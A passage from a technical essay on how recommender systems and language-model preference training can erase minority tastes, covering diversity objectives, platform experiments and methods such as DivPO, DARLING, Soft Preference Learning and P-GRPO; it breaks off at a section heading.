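This list is more varied than ten comedies, but it adds a genre the user doesn't seem to want and leaves out their lesser interest. Including the horror film is useful if its score of 0 is wrong. Maximal marginal relevance is therefore a kind of exploration that can reveal a rare preference, but mainly for genres that look very different from what the user already watches.

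A determinantal point process evaluates the whole list together. It gives each possible list a probability proportional to the determinant of a matrix, in which the entry for items i and j is rᵢ × rⱼ × sᵢⱼ, where r is an item's score and s is the similarity of the two items. For a list of two, the determinant is

r₁² × r₂² × (1 − s²)

so two nearly identical items get almost nothing, however high their scores. A system can draw a list at random with these probabilities or search for the most probable one.

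Because the scores multiply the variety, a horror film with a score of 0 can never appear. An action film has a quarter of a comedy's score and would need three-quarters to take second place. Adding the best film at each step produces ten comedies. Unless developers reduce the weight of the scores, this objective protects a lesser interest only when it is nearly as strong as the main one.

Coverage objectives count how many of a user's possible wants the list satisfies:

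coverage = Σ p(g) × [1 − Π (1 − qᵢ)]

Here p(g) is the chance that the user currently wants genre g, and qᵢ is the chance that film i pleases someone who wants its genre. The product runs over the films of that genre in the list. Each additional film of a genre adds less than the one before, a property called submodularity. For the user above, the first comedy adds 0.4, the second 0.2 and the third 0.1, the same as the first action film. Coverage therefore quickly brings in the user's known minor interests. It never adds a genre for which p(g) is zero, so it is no better than calibration at finding unknown interests.

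If p(g) is the share of people who want a genre, the same formula gives the share of people a shared list satisfies. The earlier 63% guarantee for calibration by adding one item at a time also holds for coverage if everyone reads the whole list. Kleinberg, Ryu and Tardos (2022), in *Ordered Submodularity and its Applications to Diversifying Recommendations*, prove that the guarantee falls to 50% when people stop reading at different points.

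Even a list well above that guarantee can fail a minority completely. Suppose 95% of users want dance music and look at the first two items, while the other 5% want choral music and look only at the first. Adding the best item first puts dance at the top, so choral listeners never reach the choral work below it. The opposite order would satisfy everyone. The dance-first list's coverage is five percentage points below the maximum, and all the users it misses are choral listeners.

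An entropy floor requires

−Σ v(g) ln v(g) ≥ c

where v(g) is a genre's share of a list, or of everything a user has consumed, and c is the minimum. The left side is the entropy that served earlier as an exploration bonus. With 20 genres, its maximum is ln 20, or 3.00. If choral music has no share and the other 19 are equal, it is still 2.94. A floor therefore has to exceed 98% of the maximum before it guarantees that every genre appears. Lower floors stop consumption from narrowing to a few genres, but unlike the category minimums described earlier, they don't protect any particular one. A high floor can even work against a strong minority taste. Someone who wants choral music 60% of the time and the other genres equally often has an entropy of only 1.85.

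### Does variety reduce satisfaction?

Variety usually reduces accuracy, the share of recommended items that the user likes. *Reconciling the Accuracy-Diversity Trade-off in Recommendations* (Peng, Raghavan and colleagues, 2024) argues that accuracy is often a poor measure of a list's value. For someone who will watch one film tonight, four good suggestions are no better than one. In the paper's model, each user wants one type of item per visit, and the list succeeds if it contains at least one item that the user likes, which is the coverage formula for a single user.

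The user who wants comedy 80% of the time is also their example. With ten places, the formula gives these results:

| Comedy and action films | Films liked per visit | Success when the user wants comedy | Success when the user wants action | Success overall | Action's share of films watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 4.0 | 99.9% | 0% | 79.9% | 0% |
| 9 and 1 | 3.7 | 99.8% | 50% | 89.8% | 11.1% |
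| 8 and 2 | 3.4 | 99.6% | 75% | 94.7% | 15.8% |
| 6 and 4 | 2.8 | 98.4% | 93.8% | 97.5% | 19.2% |
| 5 and 5 | 2.5 | 96.9% | 96.9% | 96.9% | 20.0% |

Suppose a user wants a comedy on 80% of visits and an action film on the other 20%. The most accurate ten-film list contains only comedies, so it fails whenever the user wants action. A list with eight comedies and two action films matches the user's tastes exactly, but one with six comedies and four action films is better still, because the user almost never needs the seventh and eighth comedies.

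The last column assumes that the user watches one film on each successful visit. This column matters because of the feedback loop. After a list of nine comedies and one action film, the user's interest in action appears in the log at little more than half its true level. After a list of six comedies and four action films, it appears at almost its true level.

In the best list, comedy has more places than action by about

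ln(p₁/p₂) / ln[1/(1 − q)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the chances that the user wants each genre. For this user, the difference is ln 4 / ln 2 = 2 places, whatever the length of the list. A list of 100 would therefore have 51 comedies and 49 action films. Peng and colleagues prove that, when every item of a wanted type is equally likely to please, the shares of all types become equal as the list grows. Even a 1% interest gets two of ten places here, and anything above about 0.2% gets one. Calibration with Steck's measure requires 1.6%.

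These results depend heavily on q, the chance that a film of the right kind pleases the user. If q is 0.1 instead of 0.5, a list of ten comedies succeeds on 52% of visits, and replacing one comedy with an action film lowers this to 51%. At this value of q, an action film is worth including only if the list has at least 15 places. Short lists of uncertain recommendations, which are probably common for new users, therefore involve a trade-off between variety and satisfaction.

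The trade-off also returns when people use much of the list. Peng and colleagues considered a user who wants one type of item 70% of the time and another 30%, and who can use up to k items. With ten places and q at 0.5, the best list has six items of the main type when k is one or two, but ten when k is five. With 100 places, a nearly equal split is best even for a user who can use five items. A playlist played from beginning to end is close to the case where k equals the length of the list, in which variety has no advantage in this model.

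A lesser interest can deserve even more of the list when its items are less likely to please the user. Peng and colleagues compare this to supermarkets, which give ice cream more space than milk, although customers buy milk more often, because people are particular about ice cream but will accept almost any milk. If an action film pleases this user only 20% of the time when they want one, the best list of ten has five action films instead of four.

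When good items of one type run out quickly, even a system that maximizes accuracy soon does better by switching to another type. Peng and colleagues model this by making the probability that a user likes the i-th best item of a type proportional to (i + β)^−α, where β controls how steeply the probability falls at first. When α is above 1, the most accurate long lists and the most useful ones have the same mix of types. The mixes differ most on platforms with many good items of every type, even though these platforms have the least need to leave anything out.

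The model assumes that the platform knows how often the user wants each type. If past lists contained no action films, the platform may estimate that the user almost never wants one, and a list that maximizes success will then leave them out. Peng and colleagues partly avoided fixed types in a test on Goodreads data. For 206 readers, they compared the most accurate list with one that contained the closest match to each of ten books the reader already knew. The second list's books were worse on average, but its best book was better. However, they calculated each book's value from embeddings rather than from anyone reading it.

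### Testing variety on a live platform

In *Full-stage Diversified Recommendation*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested several methods on a short-video platform with over 100 million daily users. One method, a diversity objective related to determinantal point processes, adds the predicted scores to a term for the volume spanned by the embeddings of ten consecutive videos. A video similar to its neighbors adds little to that volume.

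Another method, called debiasing, divides each video's predicted score by the average rate at which people watch videos in its category. A video then ranks highly if this user is unusually likely to watch it, even if most people would not. The table shows both methods at the stage where the system orders hundreds of candidates:

| Change compared with the control group | Diversity objective | Debiasing |
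|---|---|---|
| Likes | +0.73% | +0.42% |
| Comments | −0.82% | −0.43% |
| Videos watched at length | +0.92% | +0.18% |
| Average time on the platform | +0.02% | +0.14% |
| Repetition among consecutive videos | −4.65% | −3.34% |
| Number of categories each user saw | −0.18% | +3.36% |

Neither method reduced the time people spent on the platform, though comments fell with both. The last two rows matter most for minority preferences. The diversity objective made consecutive videos more varied but did not increase the number of categories users saw over the whole test. It probably spread out familiar categories that had previously appeared in clusters. Debiasing increased the number of categories users saw, which gives the system more chances to detect an unfamiliar interest.

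The music example, in which users as a whole like 22% of choral works and 40% of dance tracks, shows why debiasing could help people with rare tastes. Ordinary ranking takes more than 50 displays to favor choral music for someone who prefers it. After debiasing, that user's estimate for choral music only has to exceed 22% rather than 40%, which takes three displays on average. But debiasing would also rank choral works above dance tracks for someone who likes 25% of choral works and 40% of dance tracks.

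Li and colleagues ran each test for 3 to 13 days, too short to find out whether variety keeps people on the platform. The results are also averages over all users, so they don't show how people with rare tastes fared.

### Tastes that respond to what people see

All of these methods assume that the user's tastes stay the same whatever the system recommends. Agarwal and Brown (2022), in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, drop this assumption. Their model repeats four steps for T rounds:

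1. The system shows a menu of k options out of n.
2. The user picks one, with a probability equal to its score divided by the total score of the menu. The scores depend on the user's memory.
3. The system observes the choice and receives a reward, such as advertising revenue.
4. The choice enters the memory, which consists of each option's share of all past choices.

Suppose there are 20 genres, and a genre's score is 0.2 plus 0.8 times its share of the memory. A listener who has chosen every genre equally often will pick choral music half the time from a menu of dance and choral. A listener who has only chosen dance gives the two genres scores of 1 and 0.2, and so picks choral music only 17% of the time from the same menu. Old choices count as much as new ones in this model, so after 1,000 dance tracks, the listener has to choose other genres 1,000 times before dance falls to half of the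 memory.

This makes regret hard to define, because the rewards available now depend on what the system showed before. Agarwal and Brown prove that no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret against the best fixed way of choosing menus shrinks to zero, even if it knows exactly how the user's tastes respond. Some strategies yield high rewards later only if the system commits to them early, and it can't reverse the commitment if the rewards change. Their benchmark instead includes only mixes of choices that the system could bring about from any memory the user might have.

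The diversity constraint is an entropy floor on the user's choices over all T rounds. It fits this benchmark well because, if every option keeps a large enough minimum score, the system can closely approximate any sufficiently varied mix from any memory. Requiring variety therefore rules out many of the strategies that could trap the system. This gives a revenue-maximizing platform a reason to require variety that doesn't depend on concern for users.

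The algorithm first shows menus that keep the shares in the user's memory nearly equal, and learns how tastes change around that point. It then chooses menus for reward while respecting the floor. Its regret grows at most in proportion to T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors, and the user's choices approximately meet the diversity constraint with high probability. This regret bound grows faster than the bandit bounds proportional to √T, so halving the bound on average regret per round takes about 16 times as many rounds, compared with four times for those bounds.

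The guarantee requires a minimum score of at least k²/n. With menus of five options and a minimum score of 0.1, there must be at least 250 options in total. Agarwal and Brown also assume that behavior near equal shares is enough to predict behavior everywhere else. This excludes, for example, a listener whose interest in choral music suddenly grows once it makes up a fifth of their listening. Regret is measured using the platform's reward, so low regret doesn't mean that users are satisfied. The system may meet the floor with whichever genres earn the most, and its learning stage is designed to move people away from their initial tastes.

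### Field experiments on personalization

In at least one large experiment, personalization without a diversity objective had opposite effects on the two kinds of minority preference. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) studied 852,937 premium Spotify users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, each user's home page included a shelf of ten podcasts. In the treatment group, a neural network chose the podcasts using the person's music history. The control group saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of the same gender, age group and country.

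Personalization raised the number of podcasts people streamed by 28.9%. Among those who streamed any, the entropy of podcast categories was 11.5% lower in the personalized group. This comparison is not causal, because personalization also changed who became a listener. But Holtz and colleagues estimated that entropy also fell, by 0.07, among people who would have listened with or without personalization. Differences between listeners grew by 6.0%, measured by how far each person's mix of categories was from the group's average.

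Personalization therefore seems to have made preferences that few people hold more visible, while leaving less room for each listener's minor interests. The second effect may be smaller than it looks. The control group streamed about 8 podcasts per 100 users and the treatment group about 10, so many listeners probably tried only one. The entropy of a single podcast depends on how many category labels it has, and Holtz and colleagues could not separate this labeling effect from a real narrowing of interests.

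Other experiments have had mixed results. Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2020) found that personalized news recommendations reduced the variety of what people read, compared with an editor's selection. Lee and Hosanagar (2019), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, studied over 1.1 million users of a North American retailer and found nearly the reverse of the Spotify result. Recommendations based on other customers' behavior left the variety of individual purchases unchanged or slightly higher, but concentrated total sales on fewer products. Holtz and colleagues point out that the Spotify and retailer studies used different algorithms, and that one counted products while the other counted categories. The comparison groups also differed. A list of popular podcasts is already the same for many people, so almost any personalization will make their choices differ more.

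Agarwal and Brown assume that recommendations change tastes, but this is less certain. In the Spotify experiment, people in the treatment group also streamed 10.5% more podcasts from parts of the app that the experiment had not altered, and the entropy of those streams was 3.3% lower. The recommendations may have affected what people looked for. But the shelf disappeared once someone had played a podcast, so people may just have returned to the same podcast through another part of the app.

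In the sleep-reminder campaign described earlier, effects lasted for weeks after the extra displays ended. But the platform's recommender kept learning from users' reactions, so the lasting effect may have come more from a change in the recommender than from a change in people. Guess, Knox and Stewart (2025), in *Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects*, ran four experiments with almost 9,000 people on a site resembling YouTube and detected no short-term effect of more partisan recommendations on political attitudes. They could not rule out effects from long exposure or on small groups. Attitudes may also be harder to change than tastes in entertainment.

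*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer experiment on how improvements to a recommender affect which titles people watch. It compared two groups of Netflix subscribers, about 8.6 million in total, for 60 days in early 2025. One group's recommender stayed unchanged, while the other group received every improvement the company released. None of the improvements was designed to promote less popular titles.

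With the improved system, people watched 0.37% longer and played 1.2% more distinct titles. The concentration of recommendations, measured as the sum of the titles' squared shares, fell by 5.7%, and the concentration of plays fell by 1.2%. Nearly all of the shift was from the most popular 5% of titles to those between the 50th and 95th percentiles of popularity, and the least popular half hardly gained.

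Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which the recommender suggests a popular title when it has too little data to identify a better match. Improved algorithms need less data, so they can recommend moderately popular titles to the right people. The least popular titles still have too little data, and few people would like one of them best, so the total gain from finding those people is small.

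## Training language models without collapse onto the majority answer

Language models can lose a minority preference even when developers have plenty of data on it, because the usual training method turns a modest majority in the data into a model that gives the majority answer almost every time.

### From a 60% majority to 98% of responses

Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that someone picks A depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the reward model fits the data exactly when

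r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405

At this point the minority is still visible, because the scores imply that 40% of people would choose B. It disappears in the next step, when developers train the language model to earn high scores. If they maximized the average score alone, the model would always produce A, even if only 51% of people preferred it. They therefore add a penalty for departing from a reference model, usually the language model as it was before this stage of training, and maximize

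average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π(y) is the probability that the trained model produces response y, π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one response to another can't improve the total, which means that r(y) − β × ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)] has the same value for every response. Rearranging this gives

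π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Dividing by β amplifies the majority. The ratio of A to B in the trained model's responses is 1.5^(1/β) times their ratio in the reference model's. If the reference model produces both equally often, β = 1 gives A 60% of responses, the same as its share of support. With β = 0.1, the ratio is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and A gets 98.3%.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.01, even an answer preferred by only 51% of people gets 98% of the responses. The paper also describes a hypothetical survey on how to reduce income inequality, in which 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage and three other answers get 20%, 15% and 10%. With β = 0.1, if the model was equally likely to give each answer before training, the three minority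 answers together would make up about 0.004% of its responses afterward.

Raising β is only a partial solution, because it also keeps the trained model closer to the reference model. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the trained model inherits the reference model's bias even if the reward model is perfect. If the reference model produces A nine times as often as B, training with β = 1 results in A for 93% of responses. If it produces B nine times as often as A, training results in A for only 14%, although most people prefer A. In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the response a minority prefers almost disappears. Stopping training before it reaches the optimum reduces the distortion but does not remove it.

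When B nearly disappears, the next round of data also measures preferences less precisely. Suppose developers collect comparisons by drawing two responses at random from the current model. If the model produces A and B equally often, about 500 of every 1,000 pairs contain both. When A makes up 98.3% of responses, only about 34 do, and the standard error of the estimated support for A rises from 2 to 8 percentage points. If developers then use the new model as the reference for another round of training with the same scores, B falls to 0.03% of responses, and only one pair in about 1,700 contains both. By then, developers would be unlikely to notice if most people came to prefer B.

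### Rewarding rare or different responses

Training can reduce variety even when there is no majority to amplify. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct invent 10,000 people, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. The number of distinct names, cities and occupations averaged 24% of the number of valid answers. This fell to 20% after direct preference optimization, and to 9% when the model kept generating new training data for itself. The scoring rule checked only the format of each answer, so it did not favor one name over another.

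Their alternative, DivPO, changes which responses the model learns from:

1. The model generates a pool of responses to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. The method takes the responses with scores near the top of the pool and those with scores near the bottom. A setting, ρ, fixes the width of each band as a percentage of the range of scores.
3. It labels the most unusual response in the top band as preferred and the most common one in the bottom band as rejected.
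4. The model trains on these pairs with direct preference optimization.

A response can count as unusual if the model rarely produces it, it contains rare words, or another language model judges it to be different. In the test with invented people, DivPO raised the share of distinct details to 54% with no loss of quality. In a second task, the model listed five words for a story with a given title. With ρ at 30%, DivPO's lists were 74.6% more varied than those from ordinary direct preference optimization, but their quality score was 6.4% lower.

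DivPO promotes responses that the model rarely produces, which are not necessarily the ones a minority of people want. Suppose the scores in a pool span four points and ρ is 30%, so the top band is 1.2 points wide. That band includes B in the 60/40 example, but it excludes any response that fewer than 23% of people prefer to the best one. A response that only 5% prefer scores 2.9 points below the best and falls in the bottom band. DivPO probably won't reject it, because it rejects the most common response in that band, but it won't promote it either.

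*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents DARLING, a method that rewards differences in meaning rather than wording. DARLING uses a classifier to decide whether two responses to the same prompt are equivalent, then multiplies each response's quality score by the share of the other responses that differ from it. If two out of four jokes about programming use the same pun, those two jokes' scores are multiplied by 2/3, while the other two keep their full scores.

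Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the average number of different answers Llama-3.1-8B gave to the same prompt from 5.28 to 2.08 on one benchmark. DARLING raised it to 5.49, and its responses also had a higher win rate with GPT-4o as judge (55.2%, compared with 48.7% for ordinary training). When asked for one shop that sells leather wallets, the original version of the larger Llama-3.3-70B answered Amazon all four times. After training with DARLING, it answered Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again.

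These answers differ in content, but their proportions have no fixed connection to how many people want each one. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so adding the same number to every score leaves the predicted choices unchanged, but it changes DARLING's rewards. If B scores 1 and A scores 1.405, the two earn equal rewards when A makes up 58% of responses. If they score 10 and 10.405, the balance is at 51%. If 95% of people prefer A, the balance is at 80% when B scores 1 and 56% when B scores 10. These figures ignore the penalty for departing from the reference model. DARLING can bring back a minority response only if the model already produces it occasionally, and the response's share then depends on an arbitrary zero point.

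*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), which trains a model to respond in different roles, uses DivPO and DARLING as baselines. It also notes that developers can combine training for variety with methods used during generation, such as prompting for varied answers.

### Separating variety from the reference model

Soft Preference Learning, the method of Slocum and colleagues, aims at the population's proportions. It starts from the fact that the usual penalty combines two terms. One is the cross-entropy, which is high when the trained model produces responses that are improbable under the reference model. The other is the entropy of the trained model's responses. The new method gives each term its own weight and maximizes

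average reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy

The optimum is π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) × exp(r(y) / α). Ordinary training is the case in which α and β are equal. Raising α alone reduces the amplification of the majority and also weakens the influence of the reference model. The table shows how often the trained model would give response A, which 60% of people prefer:

| Training objective | Reference model gives A 50% | Reference model gives A 90% | Reference model gives A 10% |
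|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, β = 0.1 | 98.3% | 99.8% | 86.5% |
| Ordinary, β = 1 | 60% | 93.1% | 14.3% |
| Separate weights, α = 0.2, β = 0.1 | 88.4% | 95.8% | 71.7% |
| Separate weights, α = 1, β = 0.1 | 60% | 65.1% | 54.6% |
| Entropy only, α = 1, β = 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |

With α at 1 and β at 0.1, A's share of responses is close to 60% even when the reference model strongly favors one answer. But Slocum and colleagues got the best results with α between 0.1 and 1, because quality falls as α rises. One of their main examples uses α = 0.2, which would still give A 88% of responses if the reference model favored neither answer.

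An experiment with Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on a public dataset of human preferences, compared Soft Preference Learning with raising the temperature, the standard way to get more varied text. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities of each token separately, so unlikely tokens accumulate, and at 1.4 the text contained many non-words. Soft Preference Learning flattens the probabilities of whole responses instead. It gave a better trade-off between quality and variety than temperature did on all nine pairings of three quality measures with three variety measures. It was also best on six of the nine when compared with temperature combined with rules that exclude improbable tokens.

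The added variety makes the model less likely to get a question with one correct answer right on the first attempt. With α at only 0.11, the share of easy grade-school math problems that the model solved on the first attempt fell from 34% to 24%. On hard problems, the share it solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from 49% to 58%, so variety helps if the answers can be checked. An α of 0.11 would reduce A's share in the 60/40 example only from 98.3% to 97.6%, which suggests that the proportional setting would lower first-attempt accuracy on math far too much.

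Slocum and colleagues also tested political opinions by generating 32 responses to each of 60 statements and having GPT-4o mini rate how strongly each response agreed. With α at 0.2, agreement varied more between responses to the same statement than after ordinary training. But they did not compare this spread with the opinions of any real population. The measure can also count incoherence as a difference of opinion. GPT-4o mini gave the top agreement rating to one nearly unreadable response generated at a high temperature. The test is therefore evidence that opinions became more varied, but not that minority opinions regained their proper share.

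### Matching the reward model's proportions

Xiao and colleagues remove the reference model from the objective and look for a penalty that makes the trained model's probabilities equal to e^r(y) / Σ e^r(y′), the shares implied by the reward model. They prove that the only such penalty is ln π(y), apart from terms that don't affect the optimum. Subtracting it from the reward adds the entropy of the responses to the objective with a weight of 1. This is the last row of the table, where A gets 60% regardless of the reference model.

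The plain version of this method, called preference matching, failed on real text. It gave the small model OPT-1.3B a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary training (higher perplexity means less predictable text). This is probably because meaningless strings of tokens vastly outnumber sensible ones. If a sensible answer scores ten points higher than any meaningless string, it is about 22,000 times as likely as each of them, but a million such strings together still get 98% of the probability.

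Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy term only to responses whose probability under the reference model exceeds a cutoff, and use the ordinary penalty for the rest. This keeps the text readable but does not protect a minority response that the reference model hardly ever produces. The cutoffs they tested ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. A whole paragraph almost never has a probability that high, so they presumably applied the cutoffs token by token. If so, their proof may not carry over exactly, because it concerns whole responses.

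To measure the mismatch, they drew two responses to each prompt and computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the language model's relative probabilities and the reward model's. With β = 1, preference matching reduced the divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The remaining mismatch is still large. Llama-2-7B's 1.57 is what a model would have if it always chose a response with 21% support. Some of the mismatch may reflect length instead of opinion, because a long text is usually far less probable than a short one.

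For Llama-2-7B, perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64, and the average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens. Entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, so by this measure the responses became less varied even though they matched the reward model better. Measuring variety is therefore a poor substitute for checking proportions directly.

### Training on survey answers

Preference matching can be only as accurate as the reward model. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, leaves out the reward model and trains on the share of people who gave each answer in a survey. The training minimizes

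−Σ P(a) × ln Q(a)

where P(a) is the share of people who chose answer a, and Q(a) is the model's probability for it. The sum is smallest when the two are equal for every answer. Survey data also have an advantage over logs, because every respondent sees every listed answer.

Jo fine-tuned a Llama model with one billion parameters on Pew Research Center questions about politics, religion and culture. On questions held back for testing, the average distance between the model's answers and the public's was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the original model across the whole dataset. The distance measures how far the model's probability would have to move along the answer scale to match the public's answers. Without further training, using one adjusted temperature for all questions reduced the distance to 0.17. Choosing the best temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11, but this requires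 already knowing the public's answers to that question. Even then, adjusting the temperature can't correct the rank of an answer that the model wrongly puts last, because it never changes the order of the answers.

This is the most direct evidence among these methods that training can restore the proportions of human opinions, but the questions had at most five possible answers. Jo also used questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as what people read besides books, which 100 people had answered in their own words. Fine-tuning only reduced the share of the model's probability that would have to move to match the human answers from 74% to 67%. On about 20% of the test questions, none of the model's answers matched a human one. The training also had side effects, including a loss of creative ability on unrelated tasks. The model had a billion parameters, which is very small by current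 standards, so a larger one might do better.

### What proportional responses mean for one user

A calibrated list can include something for each of a user's interests, but a single response often has room for only one answer. Suppose 60% of people always want A and 40% always want B. As in the earlier example of romance and action films, matching the proportions succeeds less often than always choosing the favorite. Answering A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time satisfies 52% of requests, while always answering A satisfies 60%. Matching the proportions gives the minority what they want 40% of the time instead of never, but reduces the majority's success rate from 100% to 60%.

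Proportional responses do even less for a smaller minority. If 5% of people want B, they still get A in 19 out of 20 responses. They benefit mainly because B appears at all, which lets their reactions reveal the preference. A user would see B about 50 times in 1,000 responses, which is roughly the threshold in the earlier example of shrinkage. Someone who asks five such questions a day would need more than six months to get there. Proportional responses are therefore useful as exploration, but only until the system has learned what a particular user wants.

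A 60/40 split can also have other causes. Perhaps everyone likes variety and wants B 40% of the time, in which case proportional responses suit each user well. Or perhaps A is better and 40% of the votes were mistakes. Proportional responses would then give people a worse answer 40% of the time, and amplifying the majority somewhat would improve quality, as a majority vote does. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the dataset they used, and that much of this disagreement is thought to be random error. Developers can't tell the three cases apart from the votes unless they know who cast them and ask the same people repeatedly.

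Xiao and colleagues want proportional responses only for questions that depend on opinion or taste. Even for these questions, a model can describe both answers instead of picking one at random, although this makes the response longer and doesn't work for a poem or a joke.

### Several reward models instead of one

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) propose training a small group of reward models, each with a weight and its own consistent preferences. The group is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the reward models that prefer one response equals the share of people who prefer it. In the 60/40 example, reward models with a combined weight of 0.6 would prefer A. Developers would then train a separate language model on each reward model.

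Finding a perfectly calibrated group is computationally intractable in general, but a small group can be approximately calibrated. If k randomly chosen people each contribute one reward model, the average squared error is at most 1/(4k). With 25 reward models, this bound is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of ten percentage points.

In practice, Halpern and colleagues build the group one reward model at a time:

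1. They train the first reward model on the share of votes each response received, instead of on the majority's choice alone.
2. They calculate how far the group's predictions differ from the votes on each pair.
3. They train another reward model on these remaining errors, add it to the group and recalculate all the weights.

They repeated the last two steps until they had eight reward models for each of four datasets. Groups of just two to four had a lower error than any single model that always sides with the majority, and the gains leveled off at about six. Such a model is a rather weak baseline, because its squared error on a 60/40 split is 0.4² = 0.16, whereas an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can predict the 60% exactly. The real advantage of a group is that the minority's preferences survive the next stage of training, because no single language model has to compromise between them and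 the majority's.

Small minorities get much less protection. Leaving out a preference that 5% of people hold adds only 0.05² = 0.0025 to the squared error on the pairs it affects, so including it improves the procedure's fit very little. Halpern and colleagues also prove that developers can remove reward models that disagree unusually often with the population without losing much calibration. This helps exclude extreme views, but the test measures only how often a reward model disagrees with people, so it could remove a harmless but unusual taste.

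Halpern and colleagues suggest three ways to use a group of models: showing responses from several, letting users choose the model that suits them, or picking a model at random according to its weight. Random choice has the same drawback for individuals as any other proportional response. Letting users choose avoids that drawback, but the models may not correspond to real groups of people. Suppose half of the raters prefer short recipes and half prefer cautious medical advice. Anonymous votes can't show whether the same people hold both preferences, so a calibrated group of models might combine them in a way that suits nobody.

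Halpern and colleagues had each reward model rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts, and the rankings differed clearly within each group. This is reasonable evidence that the reward models capture different preferences. The study did not fine-tune the language models, however, so it doesn't show how good their responses would be. Each additional reward model also needs its own round of training, and a service has to store and run several language models.

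### Comparing each group with its own history

If developers know which group a user belongs to, they can train one model to respond differently to each group. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, modify GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning. GRPO generates several responses to a prompt, scores them and calculates

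advantage = (score − average score of the batch) / standard deviation of the batch

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely. P-GRPO, a modified version of GRPO, calculates the advantage using the average and standard deviation of rewards for all earlier responses to users in the same preference group, instead of those for the current batch.

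Suppose responses to a minority group score 0.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, because this group's wishes are hard to satisfy. A new batch scores 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50. GRPO discourages the first two responses because they fall below the batch average of 0.425, although they are better than what these users normally get. P-GRPO uses the group's own average and standard deviation instead, which gives the four responses advantages of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, so it encourages all of them. A baseline averaged over all users would be worse than GRPO's for this group. If the majority's responses average 0.8 and the minority makes up 10% of users, that baseline is 0.75, and all four responses would be discouraged.

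Wang and colleagues tested this on MovieLens, where the model had to pick from a short list the film a user watched next. They clustered the users by profile.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best- and worst-served groups |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| GRPO with a separate average for each group within the batch | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| Variational preference learning, which infers hidden preferences | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
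| P-GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

P-GRPO was the only method with a statistically significant gain in accuracy over GRPO. In another comparison in the same paper, the gain was smaller, from 63.8% to 65.8%. The gap between groups narrowed by only about one percentage point, so most of the improvement was in the average. Variational preference learning reached almost the same accuracy but nearly doubled the gap, which average accuracy alone would not have shown.

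The benefit depends on having the right groups. When Wang and colleagues assigned users to groups at random, the gain disappeared. The gap was smallest with about 20 groups, and performance declined when there were so many groups that each had too little data. In a test on book reviews, they had no user profiles, so they grouped the reviews by star rating, which reflects opinions of a book more than lasting tastes.

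P-GRPO comes closest to serving a known minority without making anyone's response worse. It conditions each response on the user's profile, so majority users don't receive the minority's answers, and general knowledge scores held up after training. But it needs a stable group label for every user, and someone who never saw the kind of response they prefer will be grouped by their other tastes. Collecting comparisons between deliberately varied responses, as in the Community Alignment study, is one way to observe those missing preferences.

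## Varying model responses so that people can show what they prefer

Developers usually collect preference data by showing people a prompt and several responses, often two to four, and asking them to pick the best one. The data can then show only preferences about how those responses differ. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one about giving grief time. If all four replies are secular, a religious person still has to pick one, perhaps the warmest or the shortest, and the data then show a preference for warmth or brevity.

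Collecting more data of this kind doesn't help. Suppose a reply's score for one person is q + w × s, where q is its general quality, s is 1 if it draws on faith and 0 if it doesn't, and w is how much this person wants it to. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the choice between replies A and B depends on

r(A) − r(B) = q(A) − q(B) + w × [s(A) − s(B)]

If both replies are secular, the last term is zero for every value of w. A devout person and an atheist who agree about quality then make the same choices on average, so we can't distinguish them even with ten thousand comparisons.

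### What people chose and what 21 models wrote

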